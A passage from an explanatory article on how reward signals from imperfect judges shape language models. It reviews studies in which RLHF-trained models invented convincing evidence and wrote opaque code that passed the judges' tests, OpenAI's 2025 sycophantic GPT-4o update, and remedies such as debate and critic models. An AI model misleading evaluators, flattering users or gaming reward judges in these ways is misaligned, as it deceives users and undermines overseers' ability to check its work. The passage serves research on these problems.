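| Model of preference votes | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Two simplest unit tests | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while correctness hardly improved. The judges in the first row ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance when there are two possible answers. If about half of the answers were right, J had fallen to roughly −0.17, and further training on these judges' verdicts would have favoured wrong answers.

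The trained question-answering models invented more convincing evidence and kept their arguments consistent, while the originals sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the student judges wrote. The students were no less careful with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests.

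As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on the true reward. Correctness improved, and wrong outputs misled people far less often. This means the flawed rewards probably caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

Researchers dispute how much the result applies to normal training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, inspected the code and found that the question-answering policy received only the start of each passage. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off before the end, and a limit on output length may have encouraged dense, unreadable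 code.

Chandna and colleagues reran the preference-model setting with a newer policy, Llama 3.1, and gave both models the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer policy but the shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that shortened inputs are common in practice, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people with no time to read it. Their own paper did not mention either choice. The experiment is still good evidence about rewards from judges who can't check answers against the facts, as many crowd workers can't, but it is weak evidence that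 ordinary training on human feedback misleads people to this extent.

### ChatGPT's users as judges

In a larger case, the judges were the users of a commercial product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

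OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good before release, and so did a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company relied on the evaluation and trial results. The trial had the same weakness as the training signal, because both measured whether users liked the answers.

A thumbs-up doesn't measure correctness, because users aren't asked a specific question and may be pleased by a falsehood. OpenAI has published no run that isolates the thumbs-up reward, so it is uncertain how much that reward was to blame. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for user feedback has misled people in real products, but they consider feedback from hired annotators importantly different. Hired annotators do have less reason to enjoy flattery, but a confident tone was enough to mislead those in Hosking and colleagues' study.

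### Whether preferences suffer less

Random mistakes weaken preference comparisons in much the same way. If people would choose A over B with probability P but press the wrong button at rate e, the observed share choosing A is e + (1 − 2e)P. When e is 0.2, a true share of 0.95 becomes 0.77, and the gap between the Bradley–Terry scores shrinks from 2.9 to 1.2. The scores stay in the same order as long as e is below 0.5, but large gaps shrink more than small ones.

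Preference data contains many doubtful labels. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, cite agreement of only about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's public comparisons. For about a quarter of the pairs, the response that people had rejected received the higher average score, even though the models had trained on those labels.

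Some of these disagreements were real errors in the human labels. Reward models trained only on the most doubtful fifth of the pairs did worse than chance on held-out comparisons, and reversing the labels of such pairs improved the models. Models learned almost nothing from the next fifth. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 96% of the pairs whose labels the ten models supported most strongly, but on only 16% of those they supported least. The doubtful labels are not necessarily factual errors, since many of the pairs concern taste, and GPT-4 may share the reward models' biases.

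Asking judges to compare two answers cancels out their leniency, but it doesn't remove the advantage of a persuasive answer, which may win more easily beside a plain one. Wen and colleagues provide a rough test. Training on the preference model raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 23.5 points, compared with 24.1 for the model of individual verdicts. This doesn't support the idea that preferences are safer, though the near-tie may be a coincidence, since the two reward models were trained on different amounts of data from different people and neither had access to the passage.

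### Helping the judges

The simplest remedy is to let judges see what they need to check. The rerun with full passages is the best evidence that this helps in training. However, it gave the passages to both the policy and the reward model, so the 72% does not isolate the effect of the judge's access. Judges also need enough time to use what they are given. Wen and colleagues' freelancers had the whole passage but only three minutes, and they still failed to catch most of the wrong answers.

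AI can help judges use that time better. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models argued for opposite answers to a question about a story that the human judges could not read in full. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. People in Wen and colleagues' test heard only one side. In a debate, exposing invented evidence helps the opponent's case, but the method needs at least one debater that can find the flaw.

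In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model to critique code. For naturally occurring bugs, people preferred its critiques to human-written ones 63% of the time. The model also reported problems that didn't exist, but a person working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone.

Judges can also train on the outputs that fooled them. Gupta and Joshi describe this approach with a language-model judge whose weak spots had caused the policy to collapse in eight runs. Retraining the judge on phrases known to fool it cut the average number of false acceptances from 655 to 42 per run and prevented all of the collapses. A new search still found phrases that fooled the retrained judge 9% to 31% of the time. The human equivalent is to add newly discovered persuasive errors to the gold questions, though other errors would probably still fool the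 judges.

Occasional expert verdicts give only limited protection when the crowd is wrong. In the arithmetic experiments with planted flaws, a perfect check at every tenth step made a permanent plateau temporary. Preventing collapse took a perfect check at every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger. At that rate, experts would judge half of all outputs, which would defeat much of the purpose of using a crowd.

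Another option is to ask for the judgment after the judge has seen the outcome. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues trained models on feedback that simulated users gave after seeing the consequences of the advice, such as whether a recommended product had the feature they wanted. In a study with real people, these models helped users reach their goals more often than models trained on immediate ratings did, and users were more satisfied. Delay makes false but persuasive claims less effective because users can check them once they have the product. It helps little when users never get to test the answer.

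### Reward models that go stale

Fresh labels helped with Ziegler and colleagues' summaries because a reward model becomes less reliable as the policy changes, even when every human label is right. Training makes the policy produce more of the outputs that the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates, so the reward model's mistakes become more common among the policy's outputs.

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of failure in a judge that relied on experimental results instead of human labels. The researchers trained a model to propose changes to how other language models are built and trained. Testing every proposal would have taken over a million GPU-hours, so they had a second language model predict the gains from the records of 100 completed experiments, and used its predictions as the reward. When the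 records stayed fixed, the predictor ended up ranking new proposals worse than random. The researchers therefore periodically tested the highest-rated of the model's latest proposals and added the results to the records, which largely preserved ranking quality.

Fresh human labels are not always necessary. Wang and colleagues adapted their reward model to the policy's new outputs using the original preference labels, and the policy kept improving for three to four rounds. This method can keep the scores consistent with earlier human judgments, but it can't reveal a kind of error that nobody has labelled.

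Lin and colleagues took their new measurements where the predictions were most favorable, much as OpenAI had its mathematics labelers concentrate on convincing but wrong solutions. A developer with a small labelling budget can likewise focus on the outputs that the reward model rates highest. This catches wrong outputs that the model accepts but misses correct ones that it rejects, so a few low-rated outputs are worth labelling too.
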